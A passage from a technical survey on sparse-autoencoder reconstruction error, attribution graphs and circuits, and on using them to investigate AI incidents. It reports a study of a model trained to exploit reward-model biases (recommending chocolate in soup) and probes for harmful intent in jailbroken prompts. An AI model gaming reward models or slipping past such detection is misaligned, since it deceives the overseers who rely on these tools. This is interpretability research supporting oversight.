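Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, make graphs of long conversations smaller by averaging the activations over each turn. They train an SAE on the averages, so each turn has one set of features, whatever its length. These features can reveal things that a single-token dictionary misses. In one example, a chatbot wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest single-token features were about digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged ones included features for wrong answers to number puzzles. Der and colleagues chose this example because the contrast was clear, so it doesn't show how often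 turn-averaging helps.

Averaging also discards detail. The new SAE's squared error was 9.7% of the squared length for turn averages, but 1.8 times the squared length for single-token activations, which is worse than predicting zero every time. A turn-level graph could have few errors and still omit a decisive file path that takes up three tokens in a turn of a thousand.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) made graphs of individual reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from the graph's structure. On arithmetic, its AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best alternative. But only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, and a threshold that caught 95% of these also flagged 37% of the correct ones, or about 32 correct steps for every wrong one it caught. When the classifier was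 trained on arithmetic and tested on school mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.570, below the 0.626 of a simple method that needed no training.

The study therefore shows that failures can change a graph's structure, but not that reconstruction error increases when a model fails. Its graphs have no error nodes, and they describe a version of the model in which transcoders replace the MLPs.

Lindsey and colleagues give an example closer to an incident investigation. They studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes. When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

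Features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Stronger paths ran from general recipe features straight to the word "chocolate", as if training had also made the habit automatic. Yet when the researchers pushed the bias features strongly in the opposite direction, the answer changed to "vegetables". The graph therefore included features relevant to real misbehaviour, although in the graph they were not the main cause of the answer.

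A search found no graph scores for long agent transcripts or real deployment incidents, although companies' system cards may contain some. Scores for short, ordinary prompts are probably higher than scores for these transcripts and incidents would be.

### Causes that no error node represents

A graph with few errors can still miss the cause. The most common reason may be that the method freezes the attention patterns, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why attention linked those tokens.

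In a simple example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. A graph consisting only of that edge would still have replacement and completeness scores of 1.

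The same problem would arise if an agent found a confidential record in a tool output and used it. The graph might correctly trace the answer to the record, but it would not explain why the model chose that record from thousands of others, which could be what the investigator most wants to know.

Kamath and colleagues developed a way to fill this gap. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, compares the activation x_q of the token that is looking with the activation x_k of the token it might look at. The score is x_qᵀ W x_k, where W is a matrix specific to the head. If x̂ is the rebuilt activation and e is the error, the score splits into four parts:

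x̂_qᵀ W x̂_k + x̂_qᵀ W e_k + e_qᵀ W x̂_k + e_qᵀ W e_k

Researchers can break the first part down into pairs of features. Doing this for the multiple-choice question revealed attention heads that attend to "correct answer" features. Moving those features to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

But the other three parts of the attention score all involve the error. In a simple case where features supply 80% of what a head reads from each token, pairs of features account for only 64% of the score. So errors are probably a bigger obstacle to explaining attention than their size suggests. In two other designs that Kamath and colleagues tried, so much error accumulated across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs.

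An ordinary attribution graph also omits inactive features, and no error node takes their place. This matters for incidents because the question is often why the model did not refuse or stop. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer about someone may require knowing why the "can't answer" features were off. Comparing the prompt with a similar one on which the model behaved well can reveal the missing features.

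The dictionary can predict every MLP output correctly but compute it differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement between the two mechanisms "mechanistic faithfulness". To test it, they made the same small changes to the original model and to the error-corrected copy, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over further layers, so a graph's direct connections are more trustworthy than its long chains.

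Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a model's computation, even when their reconstruction error is zero. Researchers showed this in a tiny hand-built network that computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers with no error, but its first-layer features produced the final answer directly, and its second-layer features were never active.

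Training encourages this, because having an active feature write to another layer adds little to the training loss, while activating a second feature adds more. Transcoders trained separately for each layer can't take this shortcut, and in the hand-built network they recovered both steps. The shorter paths of cross-layer transcoders probably explain much of their higher replacement score, so some of that advantage may come from skipping steps that the model takes.

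It is unclear how often this happens in language models. When Gemma 2 2B completed a standard software licence, the graph from per-layer transcoders included general features for lists of verbs, while the graph from cross-layer transcoders looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows for certain which explanation is right, but changing the per-layer features altered the form of the verb that the model predicted, both in the real licence and in an invented one.

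An attribution graph may lack an intermediate step that an investigator suspects, such as the model inferring that it is in a test. A second graph, made with per-layer transcoders, is then worth building, even though its replacement score will probably be lower. If the step appears in the second graph, suppressing it in the original model can show whether the behaviour depends on it.

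## Experiments that remove or restore the error

An attribution graph estimates the influence of an error node using a simplified copy of the model. Researchers can test that influence directly by changing the error in the original model. In some experiments, they replace an activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which removes the error, and measure how much the output changes. In others, they keep the features that seem responsible for a behaviour, remove the errors, and check whether the behaviour remains.

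### Comparing the error with noise

Almost any change to an activation affects the output a little, so the effect of removing the error needs a baseline. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) tested dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2 small on about two million tokens. Gurnee compared the effect of replacing each activation with its reconstruction to that of replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, as measured by KL divergence.

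Shrinkage did not explain the gap. A few extreme tokens did not explain it either, because the whole distribution of effects had shifted. The gap also remained when Gurnee changed only one token, so it was not simply the result of errors on neighbouring tokens reinforcing each other while random changes cancelled out. The reconstruction error still affected the prediction at that token more than twice as much as a random change did. For dictionaries trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, which fits the residual stream's role as a bottleneck between layers.

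Gurnee suggested that dictionaries might be missing important parts of what the model represents. However, a random direction is a weak baseline, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose later layers respond to only 200 of GPT-2 small's 768 directions. A random change would put about 26% of its squared length in those 200 directions, on average. An error of the same length that lies entirely within them would have 3.8 times as much squared length there. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with squared length, so this difference alone could produce a gap of the size Gurnee found.

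Readers raised this objection in the comments on Gurnee's post. One argued that the gap might even be a good sign. If a dictionary has found the directions that the model uses, its errors will lie along those directions, where they matter more than noise spread over all directions. Gurnee replied that the rebuilt activation should then be worse than nearly every random change. The results varied widely between tokens, with some rebuilt activations doing about as much damage as the average random change and others doing far more.

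Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tried a fairer baseline. They took two unrelated real activations, subtracted one from the other, and changed the original activation in the resulting direction. If activations are sums of features, the constant cancels and the direction is a mixture of real features:

x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ (fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)) dᵢ

An earlier baseline moved the original activation towards another one. This also partly erases the original, which increases the baseline's effect for an unrelated reason.

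Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap using random directions as the baseline. The new baseline's average effect was generally much closer to that of the rebuilt activation. At layer 6, the two effects were nearly the same, whether the dictionary used many or few features per token. The match varied considerably between layers, and the test covered only GPT-2 small.

The claim that the errors are pathological is therefore mostly unsupported. But the error still affects the output about as much as a mixture of real features of the same size does, so it is not harmless noise. If a dictionary misses 15% of the variance, the missing part could matter as much as 15% that the dictionary captured.

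Some of the error's effect could still come from spurious material that the dictionary adds to the rebuilt activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) offers some evidence against this. In its experiments, an activation was moved gradually towards either another real activation or the rebuilt version of that activation. In both cases the output was stable at first and then changed sharply, only slightly later for the rebuilt version. GPT-2 therefore seems to respond to rebuilt activations much as it does to real ones, at least when only one layer is changed.

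### Removing errors from a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes how to build one from features and error nodes. The method applies a dictionary to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. It then estimates how much the model's answer would change if each node had the value it takes on a slightly different prompt. The nodes with large estimated effects form the circuit.

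The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", because the subject is "athlete". The paired prompt has "athletes" instead. The measure m is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms.

To test a circuit C, the researchers set every node outside it to its average value over the task's prompts. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

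faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's score and m(∅) is the score when every node has its average value. If the full model scores 6, the averaged model 1 and the circuit 4, then faithfulness is 3/5, or 0.6. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) follows a convention of calling a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of a similar difference.

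With error nodes included, about 100 nodes were enough to explain most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 were enough for Gemma 2 2B. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted both models and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. An earlier version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that the errors in Pythia account for 1–15% of the variance, so removing a fairly small share of the variance was enough to seriously disrupt that model.

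But removing just a few nodes from the circuits made the models unable to choose the right verb, even with every error left in place. The behaviour therefore needed both the features and the errors. A feature search on this task would have found something relevant, but the resulting explanation would have been incomplete.

### Restoring features after removing the error

A 2025 follow-up study examined the errors in Gemma 2 2B more closely, using Gemma Scope dictionaries and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The most influential error nodes were on the last token before the verb. They formed a chain through the middle layers and seemed to lead to a feature for plural subjects at layer 18.

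The researchers found that the faithfulness score could become enormous when the full model barely preferred one verb form, because the denominator was then close to zero. They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident, and the average faithfulness of a circuit with about a thousand nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The lower average was still misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. An investigator with a single transcript would not know whether the circuit worked on it.

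Next, the researchers replaced the residual stream errors on the last token with their averages across prompts at every layer except the final two. This removed what distinguished one sentence's errors from another's, and faithfulness fell to 0.13.

They then restored some features to their original values, while leaving the errors at their averages. Restoring about 25 features at layers 18–19 brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.75–0.85, but restoring features at layers 16–17 alone had little effect. So the errors apparently mattered mainly because they helped the model compute the features at layers 18–19.

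The researchers removed errors from different ranges of layers to find which errors mattered most. Removing them from a few early layers at a time did little harm. Removing them from layers 11–18 did the most, reducing faithfulness to about 0.3. Over ranges of eight layers, removing errors did more damage than removing features with a larger estimated total effect. These results may understate the importance of some layers, because other parts of a model can compensate for the removal.

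At layer 15, much of the information about the subject's number might be in the error, yet a few layers later it is in features that a search can find. A null result from one layer is therefore much weaker evidence than null results from several. Searching later layers will not help if the information never reaches a feature, or if it influences the output by another route.

These were short, ordinary English sentences, and the task is simple enough for even Pythia-70M. The error can therefore account for part of a behaviour even on text that the dictionary should handle well. An investigator can't assume that the error is unimportant just because the incident input looks familiar.

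### What the errors might have contained

The simplest explanation is that the errors contained features the dictionaries had not learned. The researchers doubted this, because about a dozen dictionaries in a row would have had to miss the same information, and subject-verb agreement is extremely common. But a dictionary can leave out a common signal if the signal is too small.

The researchers preferred the explanation that the model builds some features gradually over several layers. The early steps may not correspond to any concept a person would recognise, and a dictionary trained on one layer might leave them in the error. The feature would appear only once enough steps were complete. This explanation fits the chain of errors and the recovery at layers 18–19, but not the fact that the recovery was incomplete. The researchers tried to test it with dictionaries that read several layers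 at once, but could not train them well enough.

A less interesting explanation is that removing the errors pushed the model's activations out of their normal range. Later layers might then have failed to compute the plural features even if the errors contained no information about the subject. A reader raised this in the comments and proposed repeating the experiment separately for the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the error might just have been keeping the activations in their normal range.

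One of the researchers agreed that general disruption was a plausible explanation, but pointed to another result. Giving the error nodes their values from the paired sentence, which had the other grammatical number, made the other verb form more likely. A general disruption would not be expected to favour that particular form. The reader accepted that this made the explanation much weaker, though both effects could be present. The study did not include the proposed test.

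The swap is good evidence that the errors contained information about the subject, but it doesn't prove that the dictionaries lacked a feature for it. Suppose a dictionary has the right plural feature but gives it 90% of the correct strength. The remaining 10% is in the error, so swapping the errors moves the model towards the other verb form, even though a feature search would still have found the plural feature. An underestimate like this probably can't explain the whole effect, since it leaves only a small part of the signal in the error, but small losses at many layers could add up.

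The researchers also trained dense probes on the error alone, using statements about cities attributed to Alice or Bob. The probes could recover simple facts about a statement, such as who made it and whether it was true. At first they seemed more accurate than probes trained on the full activation, but with a better training method, the full activation gave the best results. The error contains readable information, but a successful probe does not show that the model uses it.

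### Circuits that work without the error

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports a more favorable result for features, using circuits with no error nodes and only four dictionaries, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart. On the same kind of grammatical task, these circuits recovered a large part of the model's performance. In one case, fewer than 20 features gave a faithfulness of 95%.

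The number of dictionaries probably explains some of the difference. Suppose each removal preserves 95% of the relevant signal. Four removals would preserve 81%, but 24 removals, as in the Gemma 2 2B experiment, would preserve only 29%. A severe failure after removing the error at every layer therefore does not show that the error at any single layer was crucial. The experiments also differed in model size and in how features were chosen, so the comparison can't show how much the number of dictionaries mattered.

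The circuits without reconstruction errors also suggested a weakness in how the model handles code. In one task, the model read a short Python dictionary of names and ages, then predicted the result of looking up a name. If the name was missing, the correct output was an error message. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens, so the model might treat a name as a key if it appears anywhere in the dictionary, even as a value.

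The researchers tested this by swapping the names and ages, so that the names were values instead of keys. On one such prompt, the model gave a probability of 66% to the first digit of an age and only 8% to the start of the error message. The researchers had correctly predicted this new mistake from the features, without using the reconstruction error. This is much stronger support than a good faithfulness score, because they made the prediction before they saw the model's answer.

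Scores from circuits with error nodes need more caution. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that a worse dictionary leaves more information in its error nodes, so the circuit may need fewer features to reach the same faithfulness. An investigator should therefore ask for the score without the error nodes.

A high score after the errors are removed is more informative than a low one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that moving a model away from plausible activations should harm performance much more often than it helps. If so, a behaviour that persists when the error is removed probably did not depend much on the error. If the behaviour disappears, the experiment may have removed its cause or may just have disrupted the model.

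Even a faithful circuit may not explain misbehaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports on a circuit for working out who receives an object in a sentence. The circuit agreed with the full model on 98.7% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but reproduced only 9.3% of its wrong answers. A version built from equal numbers of right and wrong answers reproduced 44.2% of the wrong ones. These circuits did not use a sparse dictionary, but circuits that do could easily have the same problem. An incident is more like one of the wrong answers, so a circuit that matches the model on ordinary prompts may not explain it.

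### Error size and explanations that fail

If a large error is a good warning sign, explanations based on features should be less reliable on prompts where the unexplained share is high. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested one version of this prediction by asking whether the sum of several features' separate effects predicts the effect of removing some of those features at once.

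For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest features and tried 384 combinations of keeping some and removing the rest. They used 256 of these to estimate each feature's effect, then predicted the results of the other 128. The sign error is the share of those predictions that got the direction of change wrong. Selection regret measures how far the combination with the best predicted result fell short of the one with the best actual result.

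Ma and colleagues compared these failures with the unexplained share for each prompt, using six dictionaries at layer 17 of Gemma 3 1B. They also calculated an interaction share, the part of the variation in behaviour that adding up separate effects cannot explain. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and range from −1 to 1. Each correlation uses 1,800 prompt-level observations pooled over the six dictionaries.

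| Behaviour | Unexplained share and sign error | Unexplained share and selection regret | Interaction share and sign error | Interaction share and selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.080 | 0.011 | 0.269 | 0.220 |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.114 | 0.005 | 0.430 | 0.235 |
| Identifying who receives an object | −0.013 | 0.028 | 0.396 | 0.199 |

The unexplained share barely predicted these failures. Its correlations with sign error were slightly negative, so predictions were, if anything, slightly more reliable on prompts with a larger unexplained share. The interaction share predicted the failures better, partly because it measures how badly the same additive predictions fit.

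Ma and colleagues kept the reconstruction error in the activation every time they removed features, so that they always compared changes to the same original activation. Their experiment therefore tested whether the effects of features add up, but it could not test whether the error caused the behaviour. Feature effects could be perfectly predictable on a prompt even if the main cause of the behaviour was in the error, so the result does not show that the error is unimportant.

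The design may also hide a relationship. Pooling six dictionaries mixes differences between dictionaries with differences between prompts, and these could partly cancel out. The prompts were short and similar, so the unexplained share may have varied much less than it does between web text and an incident transcript. A very large rise in error could still be a useful warning, even if small differences are not.

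Other experiments also suggest that the size of the error is a poor guide to its effect. When Lee and Heimersheim artificially lengthened the error, the output hardly changed at first, then changed much more quickly. They also tested dictionaries trained to preserve the model's output, which often have large errors that barely affect it. With these dictionaries, the effect stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose steeply. That length is substantial, since two real activations at that layer were about 82 apart on average. The same unexplained share can therefore affect the output differently depending on how the dictionary was trained.

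A high unexplained share on the decisive token weakens a null result, but it doesn't show that explanations based on the captured features are wrong.

An investigator can learn more about a single incident by changing the error than by measuring it. One option is to find or write a nearly identical transcript on which the model behaves well, then replace the incident's error at the decisive token with the error from that transcript. If the harmful action becomes much less likely, the investigator should repeat the test with equally large changes built from differences between unrelated activations. If those have little effect, the error probably carried something specific to the incident.

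## Known concepts the features missed, and what retraining recovered

Researchers can test a null result by searching for a concept they already know the model has. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, can list every London borough. But *Resurrecting the Salmon* recounts that a dictionary for that model with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs, so a search for any of the others would have found nothing.

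The boroughs that lacked their own features may still have been reconstructed, rather than left in the reconstruction error, because the model might represent a borough as a combination of broader concepts that each have a feature. To check this, researchers need to measure how much information about a concept survives reconstruction. A few studies have done this for concepts that matter to safety.

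### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features could detect harmful intent in users' requests. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20. For comparison, they trained a dense probe, a simple classifier that takes the full activation as input.

The training data paired harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers made both kinds harder to recognise. They added jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios or a string of adversarial characters, to harmful requests and kept the label "harmful" even when the jailbreak succeeded. They also turned harmful-looking text into harmless tasks, for example by asking how many words it contained.

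The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful requests included one of two jailbreaks absent from training. The harmless prompts included new tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters, and requests that models often refuse by mistake.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out prompts similar to the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt, so the activations clearly contained information about harmful intent. The best single feature could not fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training prompts and worked on similar ones, but was distinctly worse on the new kinds.

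An investigator who reads through a list of features one at a time also relies on single features. In this case, they would probably find several features related to harm, but none that reliably indicated harmful intent.

The rest of the information could be in the reconstruction error, or it could be spread thinly over many features. To distinguish these, Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the rebuilt activation, which includes every active feature. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the dense probe's score splits into two parts, apart from a constant:

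w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

The rebuilt activation leaves out the error e. If e contained nothing useful for the task, a probe on the rebuilt activation should do as well as the dense probe. The table shows how much worse it did.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Similar prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

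These figures are probably differences in AUROC. If so, the probe on the original dictionary's rebuilt activations scored about 0.951 on the new kinds of prompt and would rank a harmless prompt as more harmful than a harmful one in about 5% of comparisons, compared with 0.1% for the dense probe.

The error therefore contained useful information about harmful intent. The rebuilt activation was almost as good as the original on familiar prompts, so a researcher who tested only those would have concluded that the dictionary captured the concept. It was worse on prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks and disguises, which are also likely in an incident.

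As with the earlier probes on the error, this result cannot show that the information influenced what Gemma did.

### Objections to the test

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disagreed that these experiments reveal much about dictionaries. Marks argued that even if a dictionary split activations into understandable features with nothing missing, a probe on a few of them might not generalise better than a dense probe. On this view, the study tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the classifier may use.

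This is a good objection to the results for one feature or twenty, but it does not apply to the probe on the rebuilt activation. If the rebuilt activation were missing nothing, it would equal the original, and probes on the two would do equally well.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a large gap still counts against the features, whether it arises because the dictionaries are poor or because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model. An investigator could fix the first problem with a better dictionary, but no dictionary will have a single feature for a concept that the model doesn't use.

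Another reader pointed out that the labels define a human concept, which the dense probe learns directly. The model might represent harm slightly differently, and the dictionary might capture that representation correctly. The feature would then score worse than the probe on this test but be more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. The reader suggested testing features on the model's behaviour, such as whether it goes on to refuse.

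Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and the dictionary may have learned some of the relevant concepts badly or not at all. The dictionary may also represent misleading clues as well as real ones, in which case a probe on a few features would not be especially likely to rely on the real ones.

The features did help the researchers find a flaw in the study's training data. One of the features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the dense probe as well.

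Most other comparisons gave similar results. Smith and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues found, across a wide range of datasets, that features rarely beat dense probes, except when labels were very unreliable or possibly when data was scarce. Apollo Research found dense probes better at detecting deception. Bricken and colleagues, however, found features slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse after taking each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt.

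### Good features that a search can miss

A search can also find no responsible feature when the dictionary contains a good one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied answerability (whether the model has enough information to answer a question). It used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,000 features for a chat version of Gemma 2.

They looked for candidate features using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some passages do not contain the answer. They selected the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions at the last token. On other SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate and dense probes about 90%.

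On new datasets, neither the features nor the dense probe was consistently better. At layer 31, both did well on equations, some of which contained an unknown variable. A few features matched the dense probe on another reading-comprehension dataset, and some also did well on questions about famous and unknown people, where the dense probe did badly. The features did badly on yes/no questions.

At layer 20, the features selected on SQuAD mostly transferred poorly, but the same dictionary contained other features that worked well on the equations, the yes/no questions and the questions about people. Picking the best of 131,000 features on a dataset inflates that feature's score, but luck is unlikely to explain much of these features' performance if the datasets were reasonably large. With 2,000 balanced examples, the best of 131,000 useless features would typically be right only about 55% of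 the time.

Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard way of finding features can easily fail even when good ones are available. Combining more of the selected features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on new data the combinations did no better than the best single feature.

Reconstruction error does not reveal this kind of failure, because the dictionary's features do represent the concept. An investigator might use simple test questions to prepare a shortlist of "deception features", then find all of them inactive during an incident. The feature that represents deception in that setting could be active but missing from the shortlist.

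A dictionary may also have no good feature for a concept. Heindrich and colleagues found no answerability features in the public Llama 3 dictionaries they tried.

### The refusal direction in Qwen

A 2024 experiment found that one dictionary mostly missed the "refusal direction" in the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, a very small model by current standards, and that another captured it much better. The refusal direction is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the last token.

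This kind of concept is convenient because it splits exactly into features and error. If Δ stands for the average over harmful instructions minus the average over harmless ones, then

refusal direction = Δf₁ d₁ + Δf₂ d₂ + … + Δe

The dictionary's constant is the same in both averages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The features can account for all of the difference except Δe, so the size of Δe measures how much of the concept the dictionary missed.

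The researchers trained two dictionaries on the chat model's middle layer. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens in the model's chat format. The only intended difference was the text, which came from the Pile for one dictionary and from real chatbot conversations for the other.

The dictionary trained on chat data rebuilt the refusal direction much more accurately than the one trained on the Pile. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did.

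The difference would have been obvious to someone reading the features. Two of the three most important features in the chat dictionary were active on template tokens after harmful requests. In the Pile dictionary, one of the top features was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and another on newlines in text about chemistry. The Pile dictionary also had a feature for references to harm, which was active on words such as "bomb", but it had no feature as specific to refusal as those in the chat dictionary.

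On chat text, the unexplained share was 24.6% for the Pile dictionary and 18.8% for the chat dictionary. The gap was only about six percentage points, but the dictionaries differed greatly on this concept, so the average error was a poor guide to which concepts were missing.

A dictionary trained on conversations using the base model reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile using the chat model. This agrees with the transfer tests on other models, where the kind of text usually mattered more than fine-tuning.

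The experiment used one small model, an older dictionary design, and a single dictionary for each combination of model and text. It is still good evidence that training a dictionary on suitable text can recover a missing concept.

### Retraining on conversations

Retraining makes most sense if the problem lies in the dictionary's directions and not just in its encoder. Barin-Pacela (*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026) found that the directions were the main problem in controlled experiments. Replacing the encoder with a separate search for the best feature strengths on each example did not close the gap, but the same search with a good dictionary solved the task. This fits the small gain Engels and colleagues got from a better encoder.

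But it is hard to predict when retraining will succeed. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) notes that tests on artificial data with known directions have found substantial failures, and that it is still unclear when dictionaries recover the true directions.

Smith and colleagues suspected that their original dictionaries were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary documents in chat format, without any of the model's own replies. They fine-tuned the dictionaries on real chat data and also trained new ones from scratch, and both approaches helped by similar amounts. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the features and the dense probe, and significantly improved the best single feature.

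The probes on the rebuilt activation improved less. Fine-tuning reduced their loss on new kinds of prompt by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from concentrating information about harmful intent in fewer features, rather than recovering it from the error. That still helps a feature search, which depends on finding the information in a few features.

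Surprisingly, adding the harmful-intent prompts themselves to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some features so they could learn something new. The researchers think their measurements may have been too noisy to detect modest improvements. Still, the result suggests that an investigator shouldn't expect to fix a dictionary just by adding the relevant transcripts to its training data.

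Fine-tuning can reduce the error without adding concepts, as a 2024 experiment with textbooks shows. The researcher fine-tuned a general dictionary for Gemma 2B on textbooks in one subject, such as high-school physics. This was among the best methods for preserving the model's predictions on that subject. But the features hardly changed direction, and essentially the same passages activated them most, so someone searching them would have found nothing new.

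This could be a limitation of the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every dictionary for a base Gemma 3 model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model, in all five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, had the chat models answer them, and fine-tuned the base dictionaries on the resulting conversations.

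That is a clear improvement on the first Gemma Scope, and it makes features in the base and chat models easier to compare. But if a concept has no feature in the base dictionary, the chat version may not have one either. A search found no repeat of the harmful-intent test on these dictionaries, so we don't know whether they recovered what the earlier dictionaries missed. The prompts also came from conversations between people and chatbots, which are probably a poor substitute for agent transcripts full of tool outputs.

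### Keeping conversations separate

*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAST, a method for training dictionaries that runs the model on each conversation separately. Researchers usually join documents together and cut the result into blocks of equal length, so a token in one conversation can draw information from an unrelated one earlier in the block.

Li and colleagues compared FAST with dictionaries trained on blocks of Pile text and on blocks of the same conversations. Their headline result, for one dictionary on Qwen2.5-7B, is an error of 0.6468 on special tokens such as template markers, against 5.1985 for the Pile dictionary. Both figures are base-2 logarithms of squared error. The table gives this and some of their other results as ordinary ratios.

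| Model | Tokens | FAST's squared error relative to Pile blocks | FAST's squared error relative to conversation blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Special tokens | 4% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | All tokens | 84% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Special tokens | Not available | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All tokens | Not available | 65% |

The comparison with conversation blocks isolates the effect of keeping conversations separate. On Qwen's special tokens, separating conversations roughly halved the error, while switching from Pile text to conversations reduced it about thirteenfold. The Pile dictionary was probably trained on few template markers, if any. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table uses a version of FAST with the same length limit as the blocks, so FAST's advantage on that model did not come from longer contexts.

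The gains were much larger on special tokens than on ordinary ones, and almost disappeared for all tokens in Llama 3.2 3B. An investigator searching for features on a template marker would benefit most.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate how clear a pattern each feature followed in the passages that activated it most. In Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of the features from FAST received a high rating, compared with 7.0% for Pile blocks and 10.2% for conversation blocks. These results show lower error and more understandable features, but they don't show that the dictionary gained a feature for a particular missing concept, since a clear feature can be irrelevant to the behaviour under investigation.

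### Training on a narrow subject

In 2024, Anthropic researchers estimated that if a concept appears once in a billion training tokens, a dictionary may need about a billion active features to include one specific to it. Training on a narrower subject makes that subject's concepts much more common in the data, so a smaller dictionary can learn them.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* tested this with about 195,000 medical questions, mostly from exams, on two sizes of Gemma 2. The dictionaries learned features for infectious mononucleosis, loss of taste and fractures of the femur. Example features from a general Gemma Scope dictionary on medical text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

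The medical dictionaries explained more variance than the general one. Their error was smaller overall, and a linear map from the activation predicted less of it. Engels and colleagues suspect that the linearly predictable part of the error is mostly unlearned features and dense structure. If they are right, we would expect this result from medical dictionaries that had learned features the general one missed.

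Retraining probably did recover missing concepts, but the evidence is indirect. The features above are selected examples, and the study did not count how many medical concepts from a preset list had features in each dictionary. The remaining error was also harder to predict linearly. If some of it is nonlinear structure that influences the model, another round of the same training may not help much.

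Narrow training also requires knowing the subject in advance. A company could reasonably train a dictionary on transcripts from its own coding agent, but if an incident begins with something unusual in a tool output, such as an email in another language, that dictionary might reconstruct the email worse than a general one would.

### Training a second dictionary on the error

Instead of retraining the dictionary, researchers can train another one on its error. The general dictionary accounts for common patterns, which leaves the new one free to learn what it missed. The combined reconstruction is

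x ≈ x̂ + ê

where ê is the second dictionary's rebuilt version of the error.

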